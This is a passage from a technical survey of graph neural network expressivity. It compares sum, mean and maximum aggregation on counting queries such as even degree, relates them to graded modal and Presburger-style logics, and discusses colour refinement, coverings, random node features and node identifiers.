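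Ahvonen and colleagues prove that this happens in every floating-point format. If a node adds its neighbours' values in increasing order, there is some number k such that copies of a value beyond the first k leave the sum unchanged. The network then cannot distinguish a star with k leaves from one with k + 1, whatever its activation function and however many rounds it runs. They also note that even degree becomes easy if the aggregation may be any function on the same limited set of numbers, since it could then return the parity directly. Integer arithmetic that wraps around would also work, because an 8-bit counter that goes from 255 back to 0 still has the correct last bit, which gives the parity, even though it no longer gives the degree.

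### Other activation functions

In practice, most networks use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh or similar activation functions, and none of these networks can express even degree in the uniform sense. *The Logic of Rational Graph Neural Networks* (Khalife, 2023) studies rational activation functions, which divide one polynomial by another that is never zero. On a star with k leaves, the output of a network with such activations is a ratio of polynomials in k. The output therefore has finitely many roots, unless it is zero everywhere, so the network's answer stops changing once k is large enough, as it does for a ReLU network.

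Khalife's main result is that ReLU networks with integer weights can uniformly express every query in graded modal logic, but for some of these queries no rational network can, even with arbitrary real weights. This is surprising because rational functions approximate continuous functions very well on a bounded range. On graphs, however, the sum over a node's neighbours can be arbitrarily large. Khalife also describes graded modal logic as an upper limit on what GNNs can express with any activation function. As Soeteman and colleagues state the result, this limit holds only for queries that first-order logic can define, and the cosine network expresses even degree, which graded modal logic cannot.

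Khalife and Basu (2023), in *On the Power of Graph Neural Networks*, ask instead which nodes a network of fixed size can distinguish. Their test cases are trees in which a root has several children and each child has some number of leaves. If one root's children have 1 and 4 leaves and another's have 2 and 3, the leaf counts add up to 5 in both cases. If the network first replaces each leaf count k with eᵏ, the sums are about 57.3 and 27.5. The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem from number theory implies that such sums of exponentials are never equal for different collections of whole numbers. Khalife and Basu use it to prove that a single exponential, sigmoid or tanh unit can distinguish the roots of any two different trees of this kind in two rounds.

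ReLU and other piecewise polynomial functions cannot do this. For any fixed-size network with such units and any number of rounds, Khalife and Basu find two different trees whose roots have the same vector in every round. Each polynomial piece has a limited degree, so the root's vector depends on the leaf counts only through a limited number of summary quantities. When the root has enough children, there are more possible collections of leaf counts than values of these quantities. The trees depend on the number of rounds, so the result is compatible with Rosenbluth and Grohe's theorem, where the number of rounds grows with the graph.

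Sigmoid networks are thus better than ReLU networks at telling these trees apart but worse at expressing graded modal queries, as the next example shows. Neither ability is enough to express even degree. Any sum network can give different values to nodes with 6, 7, 8 and 9 neighbours, but the query also requires it to group 6 with 8 and 7 with 9, and so on for all larger numbers.

### Whether uniform expressivity is the right standard

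Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto argue that proving a query cannot be expressed across all graph sizes may have little bearing on graphs of realistic size. Their example is the query of whether every neighbour of a node has at least two neighbours. They take a root with m children, where one child has either one leaf or none and each of the others has k leaves. The right answer at the root depends on whether that single leaf is present. A suitable ReLU network gives outputs for the two cases that differ by 1 however large the tree is, but the outputs of any fixed sigmoid or tanh network become arbitrarily close as k and m grow.

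A slightly larger network solves the problem for any given maximum degree Δ. A sigmoid network has a small error where a ReLU network would output exactly 0, and a node with Δ neighbours may add up Δ such errors, so each must be well below 1/Δ. Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto combine sigmoid units into a function that roughly squares the error each time the network applies it, from 0.1 to 0.01, then to 0.0001 and 0.00000001. The size of the network therefore only has to grow with log log Δ.

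They also tested hand-built networks that use arctan, which reduces the error more slowly. Networks that applied arctan eight or fewer times had difficulty separating the two roots in trees of more than 1,500 nodes. With ten applications for one query and twelve for another, the outputs stayed nearly 1 apart on trees of up to 4,000 nodes.

Even degree needs a larger network than this, but a ReLU network with enough depth can still be small. Thirty folds, which take sixty units, give the right answer for all degrees up to 1,073,741,824. The theorem that no sum–ReLU network expresses the query still applies, but this network's first error comes at a node with more than a billion neighbours. Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto's construction for sigmoid networks is less favourable. When the maximum degree is Δ, the query becomes a long graded modal formula ("exactly 0, or exactly 2, or exactly 4 neighbours"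 and so on), and the network grows with the length of the formula as well as with log log Δ.

Rosenbluth and Grohe defend the stricter standard, arguing that a network that is correct only up to a given size computes something like a lookup table, while one that is correct for all sizes computes a general rule. They add that size-bounded networks work only on graphs no larger than those in training and "fail miserably" on others. This last claim is too strong in general, since a proof for graphs up to size n leaves open what happens beyond n, but it is accurate for the networks in this section, which output yes at every degree above their limit. The lookup table comparison fits the one-layer network, which has about one unit per degree. It fits the folding network less well, because forty units can handle a million degrees only by using the regularity of the even numbers.

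Uniform expressivity also does not guarantee that a trained network will work on larger graphs. Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto trained sigmoid networks and networks with a clipped version of ReLU on two graded modal queries, using 3,750 random graphs with 50 to 2,000 nodes. The clipped ReLU networks can express both queries uniformly, but the two kinds of network had similar errors on test graphs, and sigmoid did slightly better. The test graphs had the same range of sizes as the training graphs, so the experiment does not address the main argument for uniformity, which concerns larger graphs. Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto call their experiments preliminary and still consider uniform expressivity desirable, as one measure among several.

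Which standard to use depends on what is known about the inputs and how much a higher limit adds to the network. If no account in a payment network has more than a million partners, twenty folds are enough to find the parity of each account's partner count, and raising the limit to two million takes one more. If there is no known limit, a fixed sum–ReLU network is unsuitable. A recurrent network can compute the parity if its numbers are precise enough, or a line of ordinary code can count the partners and supply the parity as an input.

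## Thresholds, comparisons and ratios: which counts each kind of aggregation can express

Even degree is one of many queries about how many of a node's neighbours have some property. Sum–ReLU networks cannot express it, but they can express thresholds ("at least 3 neighbours have property p"), comparisons ("more neighbours have p than q") and ratios ("more than half of the neighbours have p"). Networks that aggregate by mean or maximum can express fewer of these queries, although they can compute some numerical functions that sum networks cannot.

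### Graded modal logic

Thresholds are the building blocks of graded modal logic. Its simplest formulas are node labels such as p. Longer formulas combine shorter ones with "and", "not" and a counting operator, as in

◇≥3 p

which means "at least 3 neighbours have property p". Operators can be nested. Grohe gives an example that in this notation is ¬◇≥2 ◇≥11 p, or "at most one neighbour has more than ten neighbours with property p".

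Barceló and colleagues showed in 2020 how to turn any such formula into a sum network that keeps a 0-or-1 entry for each part of the formula. The network uses the clipped ReLU, clip(z), as its activation function, which limits z to the range from 0 to 1.

| Part of the formula | New value of its entry |
|---|---|
| not A | clip(1 − A) |
| A and B | clip(A + B − 1) |
| at least N neighbours satisfy A | clip(sum of A over the neighbours − N + 1) |

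All layers use the same weights, and the network needs one layer for each part of the formula. Two ordinary ReLU units can replace each clipped unit.

### The theorem about first-order queries

First-order logic is a larger language for describing graphs. Its formulas start from basic facts, such as "x has property p", "x and y are neighbours" and "x and y are the same node". They combine these with "and", "or", "not", "for every node" and "there is a node". First-order logic can express every threshold. For example, ◇≥3 p becomes "there are three different nodes that are neighbours of v and have property p". It can also express queries that graded modal logic cannot, such as whether v lies on a triangle.

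Barceló and colleagues proved that a GNN without a global readout can express a first-order query only if graded modal logic can express it too. Together with the construction above, this means that the first-order queries sum–ReLU networks can express are exactly those that graded modal logic can express. The restriction holds for any aggregation and combination functions, so changing the activation function would not remove it.

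The proof uses the unravelling of a graph from a node v, a tree with one node for every walk of at most L steps from v. An L-layer network gives the root of this tree the same value as v, because the two nodes have matching neighbours at each step. Martin Otto had shown that if a first-order formula is not equivalent to any graded modal formula, there are two nodes whose unravellings are identical at every depth, but the formula is true at one and false at the other. Any GNN gives these two nodes the same answer, so it misclassifies one of them.

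The theorem does not settle whether sum–ReLU networks can express even degree, because even degree is not a first-order query. If it were, the theorem would make it graded modal, since a sum network with a cosine unit expresses it, but even degree is not graded modal. Soeteman and colleagues note that the theorem also holds for monadic second-order logic, which can quantify over sets of nodes as well as single nodes. Even degree is therefore outside that logic too.

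### Comparing two counts

The query "v has more p-neighbours than q-neighbours" is not first-order either. A graded modal formula whose largest number is K cannot distinguish a star with K p-leaves and K q-leaves from one with K + 1 p-leaves and K q-leaves. Yet a sum–ReLU network needs only one layer and one subtraction:

ReLU(number of p-neighbours − number of q-neighbours)

The result is positive exactly when the answer is yes. Being outside first-order logic therefore does not explain why even degree is hard for these networks.

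The two queries differ in how often their answers change as a node gains neighbours. Suppose v has three q-neighbours and gains p-neighbours one at a time.

| p-neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More p than q? | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Even number of neighbours? | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

The result of the comparison changes once. More generally, if the counts grow by fixed amounts at each step, both sides of a linear inequality follow straight lines, which cross at most once unless they coincide. The result of a combination of m inequalities can therefore change at most m times. Whether the degree is even changes with every new neighbour, so no finite combination of these inequalities can express it for all degrees.

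The comparison also needs a negative weight. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau (2026), in *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, study networks whose answer never switches from yes to no when a graph gains nodes, edges or labels. Sum–ReLU networks in which all weights are non-negative have this property. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau prove that every query such a network expresses is a combination of labels and thresholds using only "and" and "or", even without the restriction to first-order queries. For example, the weighted condition

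number of p-neighbours + 2 · (number of q-neighbours) ≥ 4

holds exactly when v has at least four p-neighbours, or at least two p-neighbours and one q-neighbour, or at least two q-neighbours. A comparison of p with q has no such list, since extra q-neighbours can turn a yes into a no.

### Linear conditions

Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024), in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, extend modal logic with conditions of the form

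λ₁·#A₁ + λ₂·#A₂ + ... + λₖ·#Aₖ ≥ δ

where #A₁ is the number of neighbours that satisfy the formula A₁, and the coefficients λ and the bound δ are whole numbers, possibly negative. The formulas inside may contain further conditions of the same kind.

| Query | Linear condition |
|---|---|
| At least 3 neighbours have p | #p ≥ 3 |
| More neighbours have p than q | #p − #q ≥ 1 |
| At least half of the neighbours have p | 2·#p − #all ≥ 0 |
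| Equally many neighbours have p and q | #p − #q ≥ 0 and #q − #p ≥ 0 |

One clipped ReLU unit checks whether the weighted count λ₁·#A₁ + ... + λₖ·#Aₖ is at least δ by computing clip(λ₁·#A₁ + ... + λₖ·#Aₖ − δ + 1). The weighted count is a whole number, so the value inside the brackets is at least 1 when the condition holds and at most 0 when it fails.

Benedikt and colleagues call these conditions Presburger quantifiers, after Presburger arithmetic, the logic of whole numbers with addition. Presburger arithmetic can define the even numbers, but these conditions lack the number variable that definition needs.

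Benedikt and colleagues also prove the converse for sum networks with rational weights and activation functions that are constant outside some range, such as the clipped ReLU. Every query such a network expresses can be written as a formula with linear conditions. Every entry starts as 0 or 1. Because the weights are rational, all weighted sums in the next layer are multiples of some fixed fraction, and only finitely many of these multiples lie in the range where the activation function varies. Each entry therefore has only finitely many possible values, however large the graph, and a formula can describe when each value occurs. The argument fails if a weight is √2, because infinitely many values are then possible.

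This result covers all queries, not just the first-order ones covered by the 2020 theorem. *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) describes this extension as adding "mild forms of arithmetic" to the logic. A network can also lose the ability to compare counts if its aggregation ignores repeated values beyond a fixed limit. *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025) matches these bounded networks with fragments of first-order logic, including graded modal logic.

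### Other activation functions and polynomial conditions

Ordinary ReLU networks can express more than linear conditions on neighbours, because a node can pass on an arbitrarily large count. Consider the query "v's neighbours have, in total, more p-neighbours than q-neighbours". A ReLU network stores both counts at each node in its first layer, then sums each count over v's neighbours and compares the totals in the second. A network with clipped ReLU and rational weights cannot do this. Suppose v has two neighbours, one with a p-leaves and the other with b q-leaves. Each neighbour can pass on only finitely many values, so some two values of a, say 10 and 50, must have the same effect on v. If b is 10, the right answer is no when a is 10 and yes when a is 50, but the network gives the same answer for both.

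In 2025, Barceló and colleagues studied networks that may also contain linear layers, which apply no activation function. Clipped ReLU is then enough for this example, because linear layers can pass on the totals. But ReLU networks still compute some numerical functions that no combination of linear layers and eventually constant activation functions can. Under mild conditions, the eventually constant functions are all equally expressive. A network with only linear layers can still compare p with q if any positive output counts as yes, but it needs a nonlinear function to combine such answers freely with "and", "or" and "not".

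Polynomial conditions multiply counts together, as in #p · #q ≤ 100. Sälzer, Bergsträßer and Lin (2026), in *The Polynomial Counting Capabilities of Message Passing Neural Networks*, show that networks with mean aggregation can check such conditions over a whole graph if one node carries a unique mark. In a graph with n nodes, a global mean gives every node the value #q/n. If the p-nodes keep this value and all others replace it with 0, a second global mean gives #p·#q/n². Averaging the mark twice in the same way gives 1/n², so the network can compare #p·#q/n² with 100/n².

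For counts over neighbours, Sälzer and colleagues need further assumptions. Mean networks can check conditions that are not nested if the marked node also counts as its own neighbour and either the networks can also use sum or maximum, or all nodes have the same degree. Their results for nested conditions require tree-like graphs. None of these conditions can express that a node's degree is even, because a polynomial in one count eventually stops changing sign as that count grows.

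### Mean and maximum

Mean and maximum networks fail on even degree for a different reason from sum–ReLU networks. On an unlabelled star, they compute the same value at the centre however many leaves there are. Adding a cosine unit or limiting graph size does not help. Schönherr and Lutz point out that software libraries such as PyTorch Geometric often use mean aggregation by default. A user who keeps that setting gets a network that cannot count neighbours unless the inputs already include the degree.

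Maximum networks express exactly the queries of modal logic, the part of graded modal logic whose only counting operator is "at least one neighbour". They can therefore express "some neighbour has p" and "every neighbour has p", but not "at least two neighbours have p". The match with modal logic holds for graphs of all sizes and is not limited to first-order queries. Soeteman and colleagues state it for arbitrary combination functions and add that ReLU networks are enough.

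A mean network can compute the proportion of neighbours that have p. Schönherr and Lutz match these networks with ratio modal logic, whose operators mean "at least a fraction r" and "more than a fraction r" of the neighbours. The match is exact if graph size is bounded. Under the same condition, maximum networks match modal logic and sum networks match graded modal logic, so mean networks are strictly more expressive than maximum networks and strictly less expressive than sum networks.

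Without a limit on graph size, a mean network can still express "more than half of the neighbours have p" by checking whether the mean minus 1/2 is positive. It can also compare p with q by subtracting one mean from the other, since dividing both counts by the degree does not change which is larger. Nested queries such as "every neighbour of v has a neighbour with p" are harder. If a neighbour of v has a million neighbours, its mean is 0.000001 when only one of them has p and 0 when none has p. A continuous combination function gives nearly equal outputs for these two means, and averaging over v's neighbours can make the difference even smaller. If the graph has at most n nodes, different proportions are at least 1/n² apart, and a large enough weight separates them.

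Schönherr and Lutz determine what mean networks can express on graphs of all sizes. They assume that the combination functions are continuous, as in ReLU networks, and that the final answer depends on whether one output passes a threshold. Under these assumptions, the only monadic second-order queries that mean networks can express are those of a fragment of modal logic that does not mix "some neighbour" with "every neighbour", so they are weaker on these queries than maximum networks. If the combination functions may be discontinuous, mean networks can express all of ratio modal logic. If the combination functions must be continuous but the final classification may be arbitrary, mean networks express exactly modal logic among the monadic second-order queries. Ratio queries such as "more than half" are outside monadic second-order logic, so they do not contradict these limits.

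### What mean and maximum compute better than sum

For numerical outputs, neither mean nor maximum aggregation can replace the other. Rosenbluth and colleagues use a star graph with k leaves of value 0 and one more leaf whose value b is 0 or 1. The maximum over the leaves is b, and the mean is b/(k + 1). They prove that mean networks cannot approximate the maximum and that maximum networks cannot approximate the mean.

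Sum networks can approximate both kinds of network to any accuracy if all starting values are between 0 and 1. In Rosenbluth and colleagues' construction, the size of the sum network grows polynomially with the required accuracy and exponentially with the depth of the network it imitates. They do not know whether smaller networks would be enough.

Sum networks lose this ability if starting values can be arbitrarily large. For example, in the earlier star whose k leaves all hold the number c, one layer of mean or maximum aggregation gives the centre the value c, but no sum network's output there stays close to c for all k and c.

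This problem can arise even when the starting values are small, because a sum layer can create large values itself. If every node starts at 1, one sum layer gives each node its degree, and a mean layer then gives each node the average degree of its neighbours. Rosenbluth and colleagues test such combinations on graphs where a node has k neighbours, all joined to the same c further nodes. Each neighbour has degree c + 1, so the average is also c + 1. They prove that networks using only sums cannot approximate functions of this kind, even though every node has the same starting value. A network that must compute both counts and averages should therefore use both aggregations.

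The table below compares the aggregations on five yes-or-no queries, where a single network must be correct on graphs of all sizes. The mean and maximum networks use ReLU, and any positive output counts as yes. If the outputs for yes and no had to differ by a fixed margin, mean networks would fail on all five queries, because the proportions they compute can be arbitrarily close to the point where the answer changes.

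| Query | Sum with ReLU | Sum with any continuous function | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 neighbour has p | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| At least 3 neighbours have p | yes | yes | no | no |
| More neighbours have p than q | yes | yes | yes | no |
| More than half of the neighbours have p | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The number of neighbours is even | no | yes | no | no |

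## Triangle or six-cycle: a limit that comes from invariance

With a suitable continuous combination function, a sum network can express all five queries in the table above, including even degree. But no combination function lets it express "v lies on a triangle", meaning that two of v's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. A triangle and a six-cycle (a ring of six nodes) are enough to prove this. The query is true at every node of the triangle and false at every node of the six-cycle.

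Suppose all nodes start with the same value x. Every node in both graphs has exactly two neighbours, so every node computes

new value = comb( x, agg{ x, x } )

All nine nodes therefore hold the same value after the first layer and, by the same reasoning, after every later layer. The network then gives the same answer for all nine nodes, which is wrong on the six-cycle if the answer is yes and wrong on the triangle if it is no.

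The changes that made even degree expressible do not help here. Capping the degree changes nothing, because no node has more than two neighbours. More layers, a number of rounds that depends on the input, a cosine unit or a different aggregation function all leave the nine values equal. A global readout can distinguish these two graphs by their number of nodes, but it cannot distinguish the six-cycle from two separate triangles, which also have six nodes.

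### Colour refinement

Colour refinement is a procedure for finding nodes that a GNN must treat alike. At the start, nodes with the same label get the same colour. In each round, two nodes get the same new colour exactly when they have the same old colour and their neighbours have the same multiset of old colours.

In the four-node graph from the beginning (a triangle with a tail), all nodes start with the same colour. The first round separates them by degree.

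| Node | Neighbours | Colour after round 1 | Neighbours' colours after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | red (2 neighbours) | red, blue |
| b | a, c | red (2 neighbours) | red, blue |
| c | a, b, d | blue (3 neighbours) | red, red, green |
| d | c | green (1 neighbour) | blue |

Nodes a and b still match in the last column, so neither the second round nor any later round separates them. On the triangle and the six-cycle, even the first round separates no nodes, because all nodes start with the same colour and each has two neighbours.

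A GNN layer has the same form as a round of colour refinement, because a node's new vector depends only on its old vector and the multiset of its neighbours' vectors. Nodes with the same colour after L rounds therefore have the same vector after L layers, whatever the weights.

### Coverings

A covering is a map from the nodes of one graph to the nodes of another that preserves labels and matches the neighbours of each node one-to-one with the neighbours of its image. If we number the six-cycle from 1 to 6 and the triangle from 1 to 3, we get a covering by leaving 1, 2 and 3 as they are and subtracting 3 from 4, 5 and 6.

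| Node of the six-cycle | Its neighbours | Image in the triangle | Images of its neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 6 | 1 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | 3 | 2 and 1 |
| 4 | 3 and 5 | 1 | 3 and 2 |
| 5 | 4 and 6 | 2 | 1 and 3 |
| 6 | 5 and 1 | 3 | 2 and 1 |

Walking once around the six-cycle corresponds to walking twice around the triangle. Each node of the six-cycle and its image in the triangle start with the same colour, and since their neighbours match, their colours still match after every round.

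A similar construction works for any graph. Make a black copy and a white copy of every node, and for each edge between u and v, join black u to white v and white u to black v. The map that sends both copies of a node to the original is a covering. The new graph contains no triangles, because every edge joins a black node to a white one, and three nodes in a ring cannot alternate between two colours. For the triangle with a tail, the result is a six-cycle with tails at two opposite nodes. So whenever a GNN without readout correctly outputs yes at a node on a triangle, it wrongly outputs yes at both copies of that node in the triangle-free graph.

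Two graphs can also look alike when neither covers the other. Soeteman and colleagues use a 1982 theorem by Frank Thomson Leighton: if colour refinement never separates a node in one connected graph from a node in another, some finite graph covers both graphs, and a single node in it lies over both nodes. For example, a twelve-cycle covers both a triangle and a four-cycle.

### Queries that a fixed number of rounds settles

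A fixed number of rounds r settles a query if any two nodes with the same colour after r rounds have the same answer, even when they belong to different graphs. Sum networks with continuous combination functions can express every such query, even if the output must be at least 1 for yes and at most 0 for no. Soeteman and colleagues also prove that sum networks can express no other node queries, whatever their combination functions.

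They also prove that a fixed number of rounds can settle a query exactly when the query meets two conditions. Its answer at a node must depend only on the part of the graph within some fixed distance r of that node, and it must be the same for any two nodes that colour refinement never separates. These conditions are not obviously enough, because two nodes can share a colour for r rounds and separate later. The proof replaces each graph with a covering that has no short cycles, so the surroundings of each node form a tree. If the roots of two trees have the same colour after r rounds, the trees are identical down to depth r, so the query must have the same answer at both roots.

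One round is enough to answer the even-degree query, because nodes with different degrees get different colours in that round. Invariance therefore does not rule out a network for this query. Sum–ReLU networks cannot express it because their units can compute only a limited class of functions. By contrast, no number of rounds is enough to answer the triangle query.

| Query about v | Rounds that settle it | Sum with any combination function | Sum with ReLU |
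|---|---|---|---|
| It has at least 3 neighbours | 1 | yes | yes |
| It has an even number of neighbours | 1 | yes | no |
| Some neighbour has an even number of neighbours | 2 | yes | no |
| Some path leads from v to a node labelled p | no fixed number | no | no |
| It lies on a triangle | none | no | no |

ReLU networks cannot express the third query on stars, where each leaf is adjacent only to the centre and the leaf's output is also eventually polynomial. The path query fails because of locality. Colour refinement eventually detects a node labelled p, but it needs more rounds as the distance grows, so repeating the layers often enough would help. To answer the triangle query, the network needs information that its inputs and update rule do not supply.

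ReLU also limits how many nodes a network can tell apart. The common claim that GNNs match colour refinement holds for ReLU networks only if a different network may be used for each graph size. Rosenbluth (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, shows that the number of different values a single ReLU network with rational weights and sum, mean or maximum aggregation can produce on unlabelled graphs with n nodes grows at most polynomially in n. Because the number of layers is fixed, the numbers inside the network have at most about c · log n binary digits for some constant c, which allows only about nᶜ different values. By contrast, two rounds of colour refinement produce at least 92,378 colours on graphs with 21 nodes and more than 68 billion on graphs with 41.

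### Random numbers at the nodes

One way to break the invariance is to give each node a random number as an extra input. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) explains why this reveals triangles. A three-step walk that ends where it began goes around a triangle. So if no two nodes draw the same number, a node lies on a triangle exactly when its own number is among those it receives along three-step walks.

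Node 1 has eight three-step walks in each of our two graphs, since every step offers two choices.

| Graph | Where the eight walks from node 1 end |
|---|---|
| Triangle | twice at node 1, three times at node 2, three times at node 3 |
| Six-cycle | twice at node 4, three times at node 2, three times at node 6 |

A small sum–ReLU network can make use of this difference. Each node i draws a number rᵢ, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Three layers of plain summing then give node 1 the total

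s = 2r₁ + 3r₂ + 3r₃ on the triangle

s = 2r₄ + 3r₂ + 3r₆ on the six-cycle

The last combination function computes |s + 8r₁| − 8. Because s lies between −8 and 8 and r₁ is 1 or −1, this equals r₁ · s. On the triangle, r₁ · s contains the term 2r₁ · r₁, which is always 2. All other terms multiply the numbers of two different nodes and average to zero. The average output is therefore 2 on the triangle and 0 on the six-cycle.

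But a single run is unreliable. On the triangle the output is 8, 2 or −4, and on the six-cycle it falls between −8 and 8, depending on the random signs. If we average 100 runs and answer yes when the average exceeds 1, about 1 or 2% of the answers are wrong.

An ordinary GNN always gives the same output at nodes with the same position in the graph, but random features remove this guarantee. If the three nodes of the triangle draw 1, 1 and −1, this network outputs 2 at two of them and −4 at the third, although their positions are identical. Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization* that the probability distribution of the output still does not depend on how the nodes are named. The invariance therefore holds on average, but not necessarily in a single run.

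Training can make a network less sensitive to which random features it draws. In *Random Features Strengthen Graph Neural Networks*, Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2020) trained networks to find nodes on triangles in random graphs where every node has three neighbours. An ordinary GNN must give the same answer at every node of such graphs. They then ran a trained network with random features on four test nodes, two on triangles and two not, 20 times with different random numbers. The network's vectors for these nodes stayed on the correct side of the boundary between the two classes. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that a user could add the presence of a triangle as an input, but say that too many kinds of substructure may matter to add them all by hand.

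### What random features make possible in general

Abboud and colleagues prove that random features remove the limit of colour refinement for every graph size. Their theorem covers any function on graphs with at most n nodes that does not depend on how the nodes are named. For any tolerance ε and error probability δ, some network with random features and a global readout approximates the function to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ on each such graph. They state the theorem for functions of whole graphs and note that it extends to functions of nodes.

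The proof uses random numbers to name the nodes. If each of 100 nodes gets a random value out of a million, the chance that any of the 4,950 pairs of nodes share a value is below 0.5%. When all names differ, a logical formula can describe the whole graph by listing which names are neighbours. A GNN can evaluate such a formula, and joining many of these formulas with "or" covers every graph on which the answer is yes. As Grohe notes, the resulting networks have size exponential in n and depth proportional to n.

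For smaller networks, Grohe considers the same families of bounded depth and polynomial weight as before. With random features and a global readout, these families compute exactly the node queries in TC⁰, if each answer must be right with probability at least 3/4. The random numbers almost always give the nodes a definite order, and on ordered graphs, first-order logic with counting and built-in relations can define every query in TC⁰. The families cannot go beyond TC⁰, because for each graph size some fixed list of random draws gives the right answers on all graphs of that size, and a circuit can have this list built in. It is not known what these families can compute without a readout.

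These theorems allow a different network for each graph size. *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes* (2026) proves that universality with random features fails when all graph sizes are considered together, and it gives lower bounds on the number of random trials.

Abboud and colleagues also tested random features on 600 pairs of graphs that encode logical formulas. In each pair, one formula can be made true and the other cannot, but colour refinement does not separate the graphs, so an ordinary GNN must score exactly 50%. Adding random features raised accuracy to between 96.6% and 98.0%, depending on the distribution of the random numbers. A network that stores a vector for every group of three nodes, rather than for every node, reached 99.7%. It needed about 10 passes through the training data, while the networks with random features needed more than 100 and careful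 tuning. Another network that can in theory separate these pairs stayed at 50%.

Random features can also displace useful information. In a second dataset, Abboud and colleagues changed half of the pairs so that colour refinement could separate them. A network whose starting vectors were completely random scored below 60% on these easier pairs because it no longer received the node types. A network with half of its vector entries random and half fixed solved both kinds of pair.

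### Identifiers that must not affect the answer

Many datasets already contain a unique number for each node, such as an account number. These identifiers can serve the same purpose as random numbers, but the answer should not change if we renumber the accounts. Soeteman and colleagues study networks that use identifiers and meet this condition. Unlike networks with random features, these networks must be right every time, so they cannot average over draws. The expressive power they gain from identifiers depends on their aggregation, their combination functions and the rule for reading their output.

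With maximum aggregation, identifiers let a network check whether a node has at least two neighbours. The node subtracts the smallest identifier among its neighbours from the largest, and the difference is positive exactly when there are at least two. If the combination functions are semilinear, so that they can also branch, a maximum network can recognise any particular connected graph. For example, it can output yes exactly when v's connected component is a triangle, which no GNN without identifiers and readout can do.

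Maximum networks with identifiers still cannot express even degree, whatever their combination functions. Soeteman and colleagues show that any query these networks express can be defined by a first-order formula that may use an ordering of the nodes, as long as every ordering gives the same answer. Logicians already knew that no such formula can define even degree. These networks can therefore recognise a triangle but not an even degree, and the reverse is true of sum networks with a cosine unit and no identifiers.

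Sum networks with continuous combination functions cannot express the triangle query, even when the nodes have unique identifiers. Suppose such a network answers yes, with a positive output, at a node of the triangle when the identifiers are 1, 2 and 3. The six-cycle covers the triangle, so if we put the numbers 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 around it, each node gets the same output as its image in the triangle, and the output is positive at the corresponding nodes. These numbers are not valid identifiers because they repeat, but we can change them very slightly to make them all different, and by continuity the output stays positive. The network therefore also answers yes on the six-cycle, which contains no triangle.

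This argument carries a yes on the triangle over to the six-cycle, but it does not carry over a no in the same way, because a tiny change can make an output of exactly 0 positive. Soeteman and colleagues use this gap to show that identifiers add expressive power. Suppose node 3 of the triangle and nodes 3 and 6 of the six-cycle are labelled p. In both graphs, node 1 has one neighbour labelled p and can reach one node labelled p in two steps. In the triangle both are node 3, while in the six-cycle they are nodes 6 and 3. Without identifiers, every GNN without a readout gives node 1 the same value in the two graphs. With identifiers, a network can compute the absolute difference between the identifier of the neighbour labelled p and that of the p node reached in two steps, which is 0 in the triangle and positive in the six-cycle.

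This number can be arbitrarily small, so the method fails if yes-outputs must be at least 1 and no-outputs at most 0. Under that rule, as the earlier section on even degree mentioned, identifiers add nothing to sum–ReLU networks. We can move all the identifiers gradually towards a common value while keeping them distinct. The answer must not change, so a yes-output stays at 1 or above throughout. By continuity, it is still at least 1 when all the identifiers are equal, and then they carry no information. The same argument works for no-outputs and for any other continuous combination functions.

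No later work seems to have settled whether identifiers help sum–ReLU networks if any positive output counts as yes. The example from Soeteman and colleagues needs a sigmoid to map the identifiers to values between 0 and 1. A unit can then compute ReLU(identifier + p − 1), which equals the identifier at a node labelled p and 0 at any other node. If the identifiers already lie between 0 and 1, the sigmoid is unnecessary, so identifiers restricted to that range do let sum–ReLU networks express new queries.

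If combination functions can be arbitrary, even discontinuous, sum networks with identifiers can express every query that depends only on a node's surroundings up to some fixed distance, including even degree and the triangle query. The proof uses a function f on the real numbers for which different multisets always have different sums of f-values. Each node can then encode its surroundings in a single number. No continuous function has this property, and the proof that f exists does not give a formula for it, so no one could build such a network.

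If there is a minimum distance between any two identifiers, as there is between whole numbers, the small changes used in the six-cycle argument are impossible. Sum networks with continuous combination functions can then express every local query, even with the gap between yes-outputs and no-outputs. Account numbers satisfy this condition, so the limit for real-valued identifiers need not apply to a payment network.

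These results all concern networks whose answers do not depend on how the nodes are numbered. Training does not ensure this independence. In *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks*, Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2025) found that the outputs of trained networks depend on which identifiers the nodes have. Renumbering the nodes of a test graph can reveal this dependence, but no finite set of tests can rule it out for all graphs. Soeteman and colleagues show that no algorithm can determine, for every sum–ReLU network with identifiers, whether its answers depend on them.

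### Exact alternatives to random features

A network can also find triangles without random numbers or identifiers if it marks one node at a time. If node v starts with the value 1 and all other nodes with 0, then after three layers that each sum the neighbors' values, the value at v is the number of three-step walks from v back to itself. This is twice the number of triangles that contain v, so it is 2 in the triangle and 0 in the six-cycle, however the nodes are named. The network has to run once per node to answer the query for every node. Soeteman and ten Cate (2025), in *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks with Hierarchical Node Individualization*, develop this approach into a hierarchy of models that, in the limit, distinguishes any two graphs that differ in more than how their nodes are named.

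Another option is to change what a node aggregates. In the template networks of *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks*, a node can collect messages from every triangle it belongs to, as well as from its neighbours. This makes the triangle query easy, but the designer has to choose in advance which patterns, such as triangles, the network uses.

Networks that store a vector for every set of three nodes are more general but need much more memory. For a graph with 50 nodes and vectors of 64 numbers, Abboud and colleagues give a total of 1,254,400 numbers, compared with 3,200 for an ordinary GNN with random features.

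## An even number of nodes in the whole graph

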